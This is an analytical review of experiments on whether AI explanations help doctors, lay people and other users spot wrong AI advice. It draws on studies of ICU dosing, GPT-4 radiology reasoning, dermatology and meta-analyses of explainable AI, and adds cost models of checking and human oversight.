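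The same research group then tested doctors with clearly dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients and chose doses before seeing the AI's recommendations. For two of the patients, the AI recommended extreme under- or overdoses.

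The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, compared with 29% of the safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract also includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. The nurse then followed a script to argue for the unsafe dose and changed the minds of only two doctors, both junior.

This result is much better than the one from Michigan, and the kind of error probably explains much of the difference. A doctor can believe that an 82-year-old who can't breathe has a high chance of pneumonia, but not that someone whose blood pressure is already high needs a huge dose of vasopressor, especially when the doctor has just written down a very different dose.

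The result would be less reassuring in daily use, where dangerous advice should be much rarer than one recommendation in three. Suppose 1% of recommendations are unsafe. If doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones, so only about 3% of those they stopped would be unsafe. Some of the safe recommendations might be stopped because of reasonable disagreement, since experts differ on these doses. But a hospital that saw doctors reject so much good advice might be tempted to make rejecting it harder.

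The AI's screen showed four explanations: how much better its dose was than the alternatives, the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death, the five most important pieces of patient data, and three influential past cases. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, mostly at the recommendation itself. They looked at the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe, compared with 75 when it was safe. That difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real increase.

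The doctors also looked back at the patient's chart and monitor no more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They had already studied both, so they could recognise a dangerous dose by comparing it with the dose they had planned. At least for these errors, a doctor's own plan seems to have been a more useful check than the AI's reasons.

### Three kinds of advice for radiologists

The largest of these experiments to compare kinds of written explanation for specialists had a more encouraging main result. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, and typed the diagnosis instead of picking it from a list. The cases came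 from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, a large language model:

- a bare diagnosis, with little or no explanation;
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses in order, with a short justification for each;
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice. They generated each format with a separate prompt, so the advice for any one patient could differ between groups.

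| | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% (first answer) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right. For the list, "followed" means giving its first answer.

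Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning is statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw only a diagnosis, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct GPT-4's errors.

### Did the reasoning expose the errors?

The last row of the table doesn't support that conclusion. Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30% of the time if they saw its reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time if they saw only the diagnosis. The reasoning made them no better at rejecting wrong answers, though they may have accepted right ones slightly more often.

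Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning don't seem to have relied much on its quality. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, they accepted it 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the reasoning was sound. If they had been checking each step, faulty reasoning should have made them more doubtful. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the reasoning.

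Part of the 7.2-point advantage comes from GPT-4 itself. Asking a language model to reason step by step can improve its answers, and here GPT-4 was right about 16 patients with that prompt and 15 with the plain one. Suppose radiologists are right 90% of the time when GPT-4 is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. One more correct answer out of 20 would then raise their accuracy by

(0.9 − 0.3) / 20 = 3 points,

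even if nobody read the reasoning. That would leave about 4 points for the explanation, and the confidence interval is easily wide enough for the true figure to be zero.

A hospital would welcome those 3 points whatever their source, but it could get them without showing doctors any reasoning, by having the model reason in the background and display only its conclusion. To find out what the explanation adds, researchers could generate all the advice with the step-by-step prompt and hide the reasoning from half of the radiologists.

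Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects statistically. In one analysis, they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead of the bare diagnosis, with about 1.7 times the odds of a correct answer (p = 0.016). In another, they kept only the patients for whom the diagnosis and explanation were right in all the formats or wrong in all of them. There, radiologists were right 77.60% of the time without AI, 89.58% with a bare diagnosis, 95.83% with the list and 94.02% with the reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant benefit. (The paper's text also attaches the 77.60% to the bare-diagnosis group, apparently by mistake.)

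This second analysis is fairer in one way, because every group got equally good advice, but it is very small. The percentages fit a subset of eight patients, for whom the 24 radiologists without AI would have given 192 answers, 149 of them correct (77.60%). GPT-4 was almost certainly right about all eight, because the list group followed wrong first answers so often that it could hardly have reached 96% otherwise. So this analysis can't show whether reasoning exposes errors, because it probably contains none.

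The full experiment also included few AI errors. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 misdiagnosed only four patients, so one unusually persuasive mistake could have changed the result considerably.

Rejecting a wrong diagnosis helps the patient only if the doctor finds a better one. Per 100 decisions, radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected about 14 of GPT-4's 20 wrong diagnoses and about 6 of its 80 right ones. The paper reports that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so they can have replaced at most about half of those 14 wrong diagnoses with the right one. In the other cases, they recognized GPT-4's error, or simply disagreed with it, and then gave a different wrong diagnosis. In practice, a radiologist who doubted GPT-4's diagnosis could order another scan or ask a colleague. An explanation that prompted her to do this would be valuable even if it didn't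 lead her directly to the right diagnosis, but the experiment would have missed this benefit because it asked only for a diagnosis.

### The list of five diagnoses

In this experiment, radiologists given a list of possible diagnoses followed GPT-4's wrong first answer at least twice as often as radiologists in the other groups followed a wrong single diagnosis. In theory, a list should protect doctors from a wrong first guess, because they are taught to consider several diagnoses before settling on one. The FDA's 2022 guidance favoured lists for a similar reason.

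The list contained the right diagnosis for 16 of the 20 patients, ranked first for 13 and second for three. A radiologist who compared the listed diagnoses could therefore have corrected three of GPT-4's seven wrong first answers by choosing the second diagnosis instead.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list narrows the range of diagnoses a doctor considers. They point to research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. People who see several listed causes tend to overlook the ones that are missing, and a list of five may look more complete than a list of two. This could explain the results for the four patients whose diagnosis wasn't on the list, but it is a weaker explanation for the three whose diagnosis came second, because their lists included the right answer.

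The order of the diagnoses probably mattered too. GPT-4 ranked them by likelihood but didn't calculate probabilities, so a radiologist couldn't tell whether the first was much more likely than the second or only slightly more likely. She would have more reason to look at the scan again if she saw "lymphoma 45%, tuberculosis 40%" than if she saw "lymphoma 90%, tuberculosis 4%". Such numbers would help only if they were accurate, and we can't assume that a language model's would be.

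Some of the gap may have causes other than the list format. GPT-4's seven wrong first answers weren't all for the same patients as its wrong answers in the other formats, and some may have been mistakes that radiologists would also make alone. A radiologist who would have said "lymphoma" anyway counts as following the AI if it says "lymphoma" too. The main analysis also counted partly correct diagnoses as wrong, so some of these errors could have been answers that both GPT-4 and the radiologist left incomplete. Counting how often the radiologists without AI gave the same wrong answers would show how much these problems matter.

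An alert need not hide the remaining options because of this result. Usually only one diagnosis on a list is right, but a nurse may be able to take several of the actions on a list, such as repeating a reading and calling the doctor. If people also favour whatever comes first on a list of actions, though, designers should choose the first action carefully. Putting a quick check first, such as a manual blood pressure reading, would do little harm if the alert turned out to be false.

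### Patients and doctors reading the same kind of text

Radiologists know enough to reject a convincing but wrong argument about a scan at least some of the time. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care physicians. The lay people judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI gave each of them 10 right answers and 2 wrong ones.

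Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images or a text explanation. A language model wrote the text to justify whatever answer a separate image-recognition model had given, even when that answer was wrong. When the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, for example, the explanation included the line "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, but a harmless mole can also be slightly uneven.

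| Change in lay people's accuracy | Answer and confidence only | With text explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| AI wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| All images | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

The text made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the answer alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. It was therefore worth having only if the AI was right more than

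6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) = 58%

of the time. At 83%, it helped on balance, but not because it made people better at spotting errors. Even explanations that dermatologists rated as poor persuaded people when the AI was right. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, one of the researchers likewise attributes the lay people's gains to greater reliance on the model.

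The physicians had a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points, and the version without any explanation helped them most. Xu and colleagues report that physicians given text explanations benefited whether the AI was right or wrong, and describe them as resilient. But wrong suggestions could lower accuracy very little on average, because most of the physicians' first answers would have been wrong anyway.

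Expertise probably protects people, but we can't tell how much from this experiment because, as Xu and colleagues warn, the two tasks aren't directly comparable. In another study, though, cited in Nagendran and colleagues' dosing paper, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

### Deciding before the advice appears

Xu and colleagues also had half of the participants make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while the other half saw the AI's first. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they had seen its answer first. This fits the results from the simulated ward, where doctors chose a dose before the dangerous advice appeared.

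Spitzer and colleagues cite a seemingly contrary finding that suggestions improved general practitioners' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed a first idea, but did little when given later. Both findings could be true if early advice influences doctors more, whether it is good or bad.

When there is time, a ward alert could follow this order by showing the falling blood pressure and prompting the nurse to say what she thinks is happening before it displays "possible internal bleeding".

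### Right answers with wrong reasons

Good advice can also come with a wrong explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared the insulin doses eight clinicians chose for 40 patients with those chosen by three specialists. The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the dose and its reasons. The improvement from adding reasons was not significant. The clinicians saw the same patients at each stage, at least a week apart, so practice may also explain some of the improvement.

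Their confidence rose more clearly, from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 with the AI's dose and 8.5 with the reasons. This may be harmless if the system is usually right, but a doctor who feels surer without being more accurate sees less reason to ask for a second opinion.

For ten cases, the researchers replaced the reasons with nonsense, without warning the clinicians, by shuffling which factor had which effect on the dose. High blood sugar might then appear as a reason to give less insulin. The benefit of the AI shrank and in some cases reversed, and the less experienced clinicians were affected most.

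He and colleagues take this as a warning about poor explanations, which seems right, but their measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence. A clinician's score therefore falls when she reads absurd reasons and sensibly becomes less confident. If she also abandons a good dose, the patient is worse off, even though she has done exactly what she should according to the safety argument for explanations. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the experiment is too small to separate these reactions reliably.

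It does show a drawback that tests using only correct explanations would miss. If an explanation can lead doctors to reject bad advice, a faulty one can also lead them to reject good advice. Suppose 5% of a system's doses are wrong and 10% of its explanations for right doses are faulty. Out of 1,000 doses, 50 would be wrong and 95 would be right but have faulty explanations. If doctors responded to faulty explanations equally often in both cases, the explanations would lead them to reject more right doses than wrong ones, even if every wrong dose came with a visibly faulty explanation.

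When an AI's advice and explanations are both mostly sound, the explanations tend to add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons examined 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and an explanation. The 0.8-point gain from adding the explanation was not significant, and amounts to about seven more correct readings out of 875 if every surgeon read every scan.

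Some studies can't test the safety argument because they use only cases in which the AI's advice is correct. One is *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, which reports that explanations helped.

The kind of explanation may matter more than whether there is one. In the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, heatmaps and other displays of influential inputs improved clinicians' opinions of a system more often than their decisions. Similar past cases and explanations in terms of medical concepts had better results on both. This is plausible because a radiologist already knows how to compare two scans, but with a heatmap she has to guess what in the highlighted area influenced the model. However, Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile, and when the AI was wrong, the lay people in the skin experiment did worse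 with similar images than with only the AI's answer.

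## What controlled studies find when explanations are added

Most of the experiments on doctors were too small to show how much an explanation adds beyond the advice itself. Meta-analyses can detect smaller effects because they combine the results of many studies. The available meta-analyses cover many tasks outside medicine and find, on average, only a small gain from adding explanations.

### The pooled results

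Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, separate groups of people did the same task with different support: none, an AI's prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. Haag measured the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

effect = (accuracy of one group − accuracy of the other) / standard deviation of individual accuracy.

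The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. In a used-car experiment described below, it was 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations there would be a gain of about one percentage point.

Two earlier meta-analyses of the same question covered fewer articles: *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) and *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024). The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

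| Meta-analysis | Articles | Explained advice against no AI | Explained advice against advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

If the standard deviation is the same as in the used-car experiment, explained advice would raise accuracy by about six points over no AI, but by only one point over unexplained advice. So most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself. The three analyses share some studies, so they don't independently confirm each other.

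An average near zero could hide large benefits in some settings and large harms in others. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, or roughly from a loss of seven points to a gain of nine. The 2026 analysis suggests less variation. When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, the average hardly changed and most of the variation between studies disappeared. Removing outliers always makes results look more alike, but this still suggests that explanations made little difference in most of the settings.

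Some of the small average gain may also come from weak studies. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which can arise, for example, from not assigning participants randomly or from excluding some afterwards. The effect of adding explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. (For the middle group, Haag reports a significant effect but an interval that includes zero, so one is probably wrong.) Only four studies had a high risk of bias, but without them the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

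Even a reliable gain could come from people following a mostly accurate AI more often. Haag couldn't check whether the gains depended on the AI's accuracy, because most studies either didn't report such details or were too similar to compare.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This is compatible with the gain of 0.52. People often do better with an AI than without one, but when the AI is more accurate than they are, it would often do better still on its own.

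### Following more advice, right or wrong

Mishra and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how explanations can raise accuracy without exposing errors. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were reasonably priced. Each participant judged 16 listings with photographs, technical details and a verdict from a language model that was right 75% of the time.

One group saw only the model's verdict, and another also saw a written explanation. Each of the other two groups saw one of these versions plus two separate verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical details. Explanations raised accuracy by 2.1 points without the separate verdicts and by 3.8 points with them.

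| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| Verdict, separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| Verdict, explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| Verdict, separate verdicts, explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

The gap, which shows how well people told right advice from wrong, is almost the same in the first and last groups. Across all the groups, explanations significantly increased how often people followed right advice. People rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (38% of the time) as without them (40%). If the AI had been right only 40% of the time and people had followed it at the rates in the table, the full display would have lowered accuracy from 53.4% to 52.2%.

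Every group judged prices less accurately than the AI did alone. Participants overrode 30.5% of its answers, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

When people could see that the AI's two separate verdicts agreed, they rejected only 25% of its wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when the agreement was hidden. Yet agreement didn't make the overall verdict more likely to be right, because the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the two verdicts agreed or not. Seeing the verdicts disagree didn't change people's decisions.

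Both verdicts came from the same language model, so the second was a weak check on the first. A ward alert could mislead a nurse in the same way if it listed "blood pressure low" and "risk score high" as two warning signs when the software had calculated the score from that blood pressure. One faulty reading would then produce both.

Consulting an AI that is often wrong can do more harm than good, with or without explanations. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. About half of them saw which features had influenced the AI. The researchers tampered with the AI's input data until it was right only 50% of the time. On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times. The advice therefore left them with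 about 0.4 fewer correct answers out of 12.

Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations have two opposing effects. People who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. When the researchers controlled for those attitudes, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer such switches. The harmful effect was larger in their statistical model.

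But participants gave these ratings after finishing the task. Someone might have called the AI competent because they had just followed it several times, in which case following the advice would have caused the trust, rather than the reverse.

The researchers assigned the explanations at random, so comparing the two groups directly is a better test. The published correlations imply that, over the 12 cars, participants given explanations made on average about 0.29 more switches to wrong answers and 0.08 more to right ones. Both differences could be due to chance. The experiment suggests a plausible way explanations could do harm, but it doesn't establish that they did.

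### Reading the explanation instead of the plan

An explanation can also change where people look. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 12 ward managers and 4 nurses tried software that suggests changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off. They saw six suggestions that each came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

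The participants liked the explanations. Of their 49 comments about them, 32 were positive and 4 negative. But they accepted about as many of the six suggestions with explanations (4.50 on average) as without (4.44), and they felt about equally confident either way.

Eye tracking showed a bigger difference. Participants spent 24% of their viewing time on the suggestions and 65% on the shift plan when reasons were shown, compared with 19% and 73% when they were not. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that people used the explanation as a substitute for checking the plan.

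That may be right, but the planners could also have been checking more efficiently. A planner who reads "reduction of overstaffing" knows what to look for and may need only one glance at the number of staff on that shift. The study didn't measure whether the accepted suggestions were good, so we can't tell whether the planners were checking carelessly or efficiently. The researchers could have found out by including a few bad suggestions with plausible reasons and counting how many the planners caught.

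The same participants had more trouble with a display of uncertainty. It showed forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences as a line inside a shaded band, and a wider band meant a less certain forecast. Many participants picked the day when the band was highest instead of the day when it was widest, even though a note explained how to read it. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

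One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences are hard to predict. The researchers didn't test a message that included this option, such as "Absences uncertain on 16 March; consider one extra nurse."

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

According to Mishra and colleagues, Fok and Weld argue that explanations are most useful when people can use them to check whether an answer is right. This is a promising account of these results.

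The idea can be put in terms of costs. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer, *c* the cost of working out the answer alone, and *v* the cost of checking it with the explanation. If checking always reveals an error, it is worth doing when *v* is less than (1 − *a*) × *L*. An explanation therefore changes what a sensible person does only if

*v* < (1 − *a*) × *L* < *c*.

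A user will work out the answer herself anyway if that takes little enough effort, and will accept the AI's answer without checking it if even checking takes too much.

Suppose an AI that is right 80% of the time recommends exit B from a large maze. Solving the maze takes 90 seconds, and going to the wrong exit wastes two minutes. Trusting the AI wastes 0.2 × 120 = 24 seconds on average, so solving the maze to check the answer isn't worthwhile. But if the AI draws its route, a person can check in ten seconds whether it goes through a wall. The drawing would help much less in a small maze that the person could solve in 15 seconds. A written reason such as "exits on this side are usually open" wouldn't help in either maze, because the person couldn't use it to check the answer.

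Results on logic questions give the account some support. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. An AI suggested answers, about 60% of them correct. The third column below counts a wrong answer as corrected only if the participant found the right one.

| Support | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
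|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the AI-written explanations, people followed more of the AI's right answers, corrected more of its wrong ones, and scored above the AI's own 60%. Explanations written by experts helped much less, even though readers could check both kinds step by step against the text of the logic question, which contains everything needed to check an argument.

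Each group had only 20 people. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one may be a copying mistake. Still, a 17-point lead over the next best group is large enough to take seriously.

Another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, in which 100 people chose the missing piece of a visual pattern, fits this account less well. People were right 24.6% of the time alone and 53.5% to 60.5% of the time with an AI that answered 60% of the puzzles correctly. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference to their accuracy. People with written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI support, although the differences between groups on this measure weren't quite significant.

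These puzzles also contain everything needed to check an answer. Comparing a sentence about shapes with the actual shapes may well take as long as solving the puzzle, which would make the result consistent with the account. But if researchers judge how hard checking is only after seeing the results, they can make the account fit almost any outcome. For a better test, researchers could measure how long people take to check and to solve several kinds of task, then predict which tasks explanations will help with before running the experiment.

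The used-car results fit the account, because the explanations described how the AI had assessed a listing without adding evidence about the car. The results could also be due to low stakes, since participants got a fixed £2.50 however well they did. Accepting a wrong verdict cost them nothing, so *L* was close to zero, and the account then predicts little checking even with excellent explanations. Repeating the experiment with a bonus for each correct answer would help separate these two possible causes.

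The account could also explain why Haag found no significant differences between types of explanation. Lists of influential inputs had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. If an explanation's usefulness depends on how much effort checking takes, the same type could help in one task but not in another.

A medical risk score is harder to check than a maze. A nurse who repeats the blood pressure reading behind a ward alert checks the stated reason, but not whether the patient is deteriorating. Say that 14 of 100 alerts are true and that 20 of the 86 false alarms come from faulty readings. If she repeats every reading and catches all 20, the share of true alerts among those left rises only from 14% to

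14 / 80 = 17.5%.

The other 66 false alarms are based on accurate readings. She has to examine the patient and sometimes wait a few hours to recognise them, and the explanation mostly just shows her where to start. If this account is right, showing the signal behind a risk score will help clinicians catch bad data more often than bad conclusions. A similar difficulty may be one reason why reading a language model's reasoning did not lead radiologists to reject more of its wrong diagnoses.

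### Making people decide first

Designers can also keep the explanation the same and add "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them record their own answer before they see the AI's. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Mishra and colleagues, such designs reduced over-reliance but required more effort.

Matschak and colleagues recommend recording people's first judgement before the AI's explanation appears and asking them to justify any change, but they didn't test either measure as a remedy. Their participants gave first answers and still switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once in 12 cars.

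The opposite risk is that people keep their first answer when the advice is better. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but their own final answers were right far less often. For each extra point of confidence in their first answer, their odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI were 42% lower. The explanation made them more confident but not more accurate.

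Whether deciding first helps overall depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose it makes people follow wrong advice 35% of the time instead of 50%, and right advice 85% of the time instead of 90%. Their accuracy improves if

0.15 × (1 − *a*) > 0.05 × *a*,

which holds when *a* is below 75%. The same design would then raise accuracy with an AI that is right 60% of the time and lower it with one that is right 90% of the time. A hospital might still want it in the second case if the AI's rare mistakes were dangerous enough.

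Deciding first also takes time. An extra minute for each of the 1,140 alerts that the hypothetical ward software raises per 10,000 patients would add 19 hours of staff time. A pilot with seconds left before a collision would not have time to decide first.

A system could ask for human judgement only when the AI is unsure. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been if the system had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI rated one option much more probable than the rest, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% the participants achieved.

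Nobody worked under this rule, though, and people might pay less attention if the system settled most cases without them. The rule also depends on the AI's probabilities being reliable. If the AI were confidently wrong, it would settle the case without the human review that was needed.

### Checking AI every day

Participants in these experiments worked with an AI for minutes or hours, whereas an overseer may work with one every day for years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Romeo and Conti's review found that the effort people put into verification also matters, so an overseer with no time or reason to verify the AI's output probably won't benefit much from a better explanation.

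*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports a semester-long study of tutors on a university statistics course who oversaw an AI assistant that helped students with exercises every week. The tutors read logs of its conversations and entered feedback on its behavior. The researchers studied this work through workshops, weekly meetings and questionnaires, then changed the interface for the last few weeks.

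A study like this can uncover problems that a 17-minute experiment would miss, such as boredom or doubts about whether the work matters. It is less suited to measuring whether the new interface improved oversight, because the tutors also had more practice by the final weeks.

The team used the tutors' feedback to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer first wanted to find out how good the feedback was. This was a sensible precaution for the students, but a tutor who keeps correcting the same mistake and sees no change has less reason to read the next log carefully.

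Overseers also need to find out whether they were right. In both car-price experiments, participants got no feedback during the task, so they could not learn when to trust the AI. A nurse sometimes learns what happened to her patient, but she gains this experience slowly. Suppose one kind of alert is right 10% of the time and another 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference statistically, she would need to see the outcomes of about 200 alerts of each kind. At three alerts a week in total, this would take her about two and a half years.

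A hospital with 100 such nurses could record the same 400 outcomes in under two weeks. It could then show each nurse, next to the blood pressure reading, how often that kind of alert turns out to be real.
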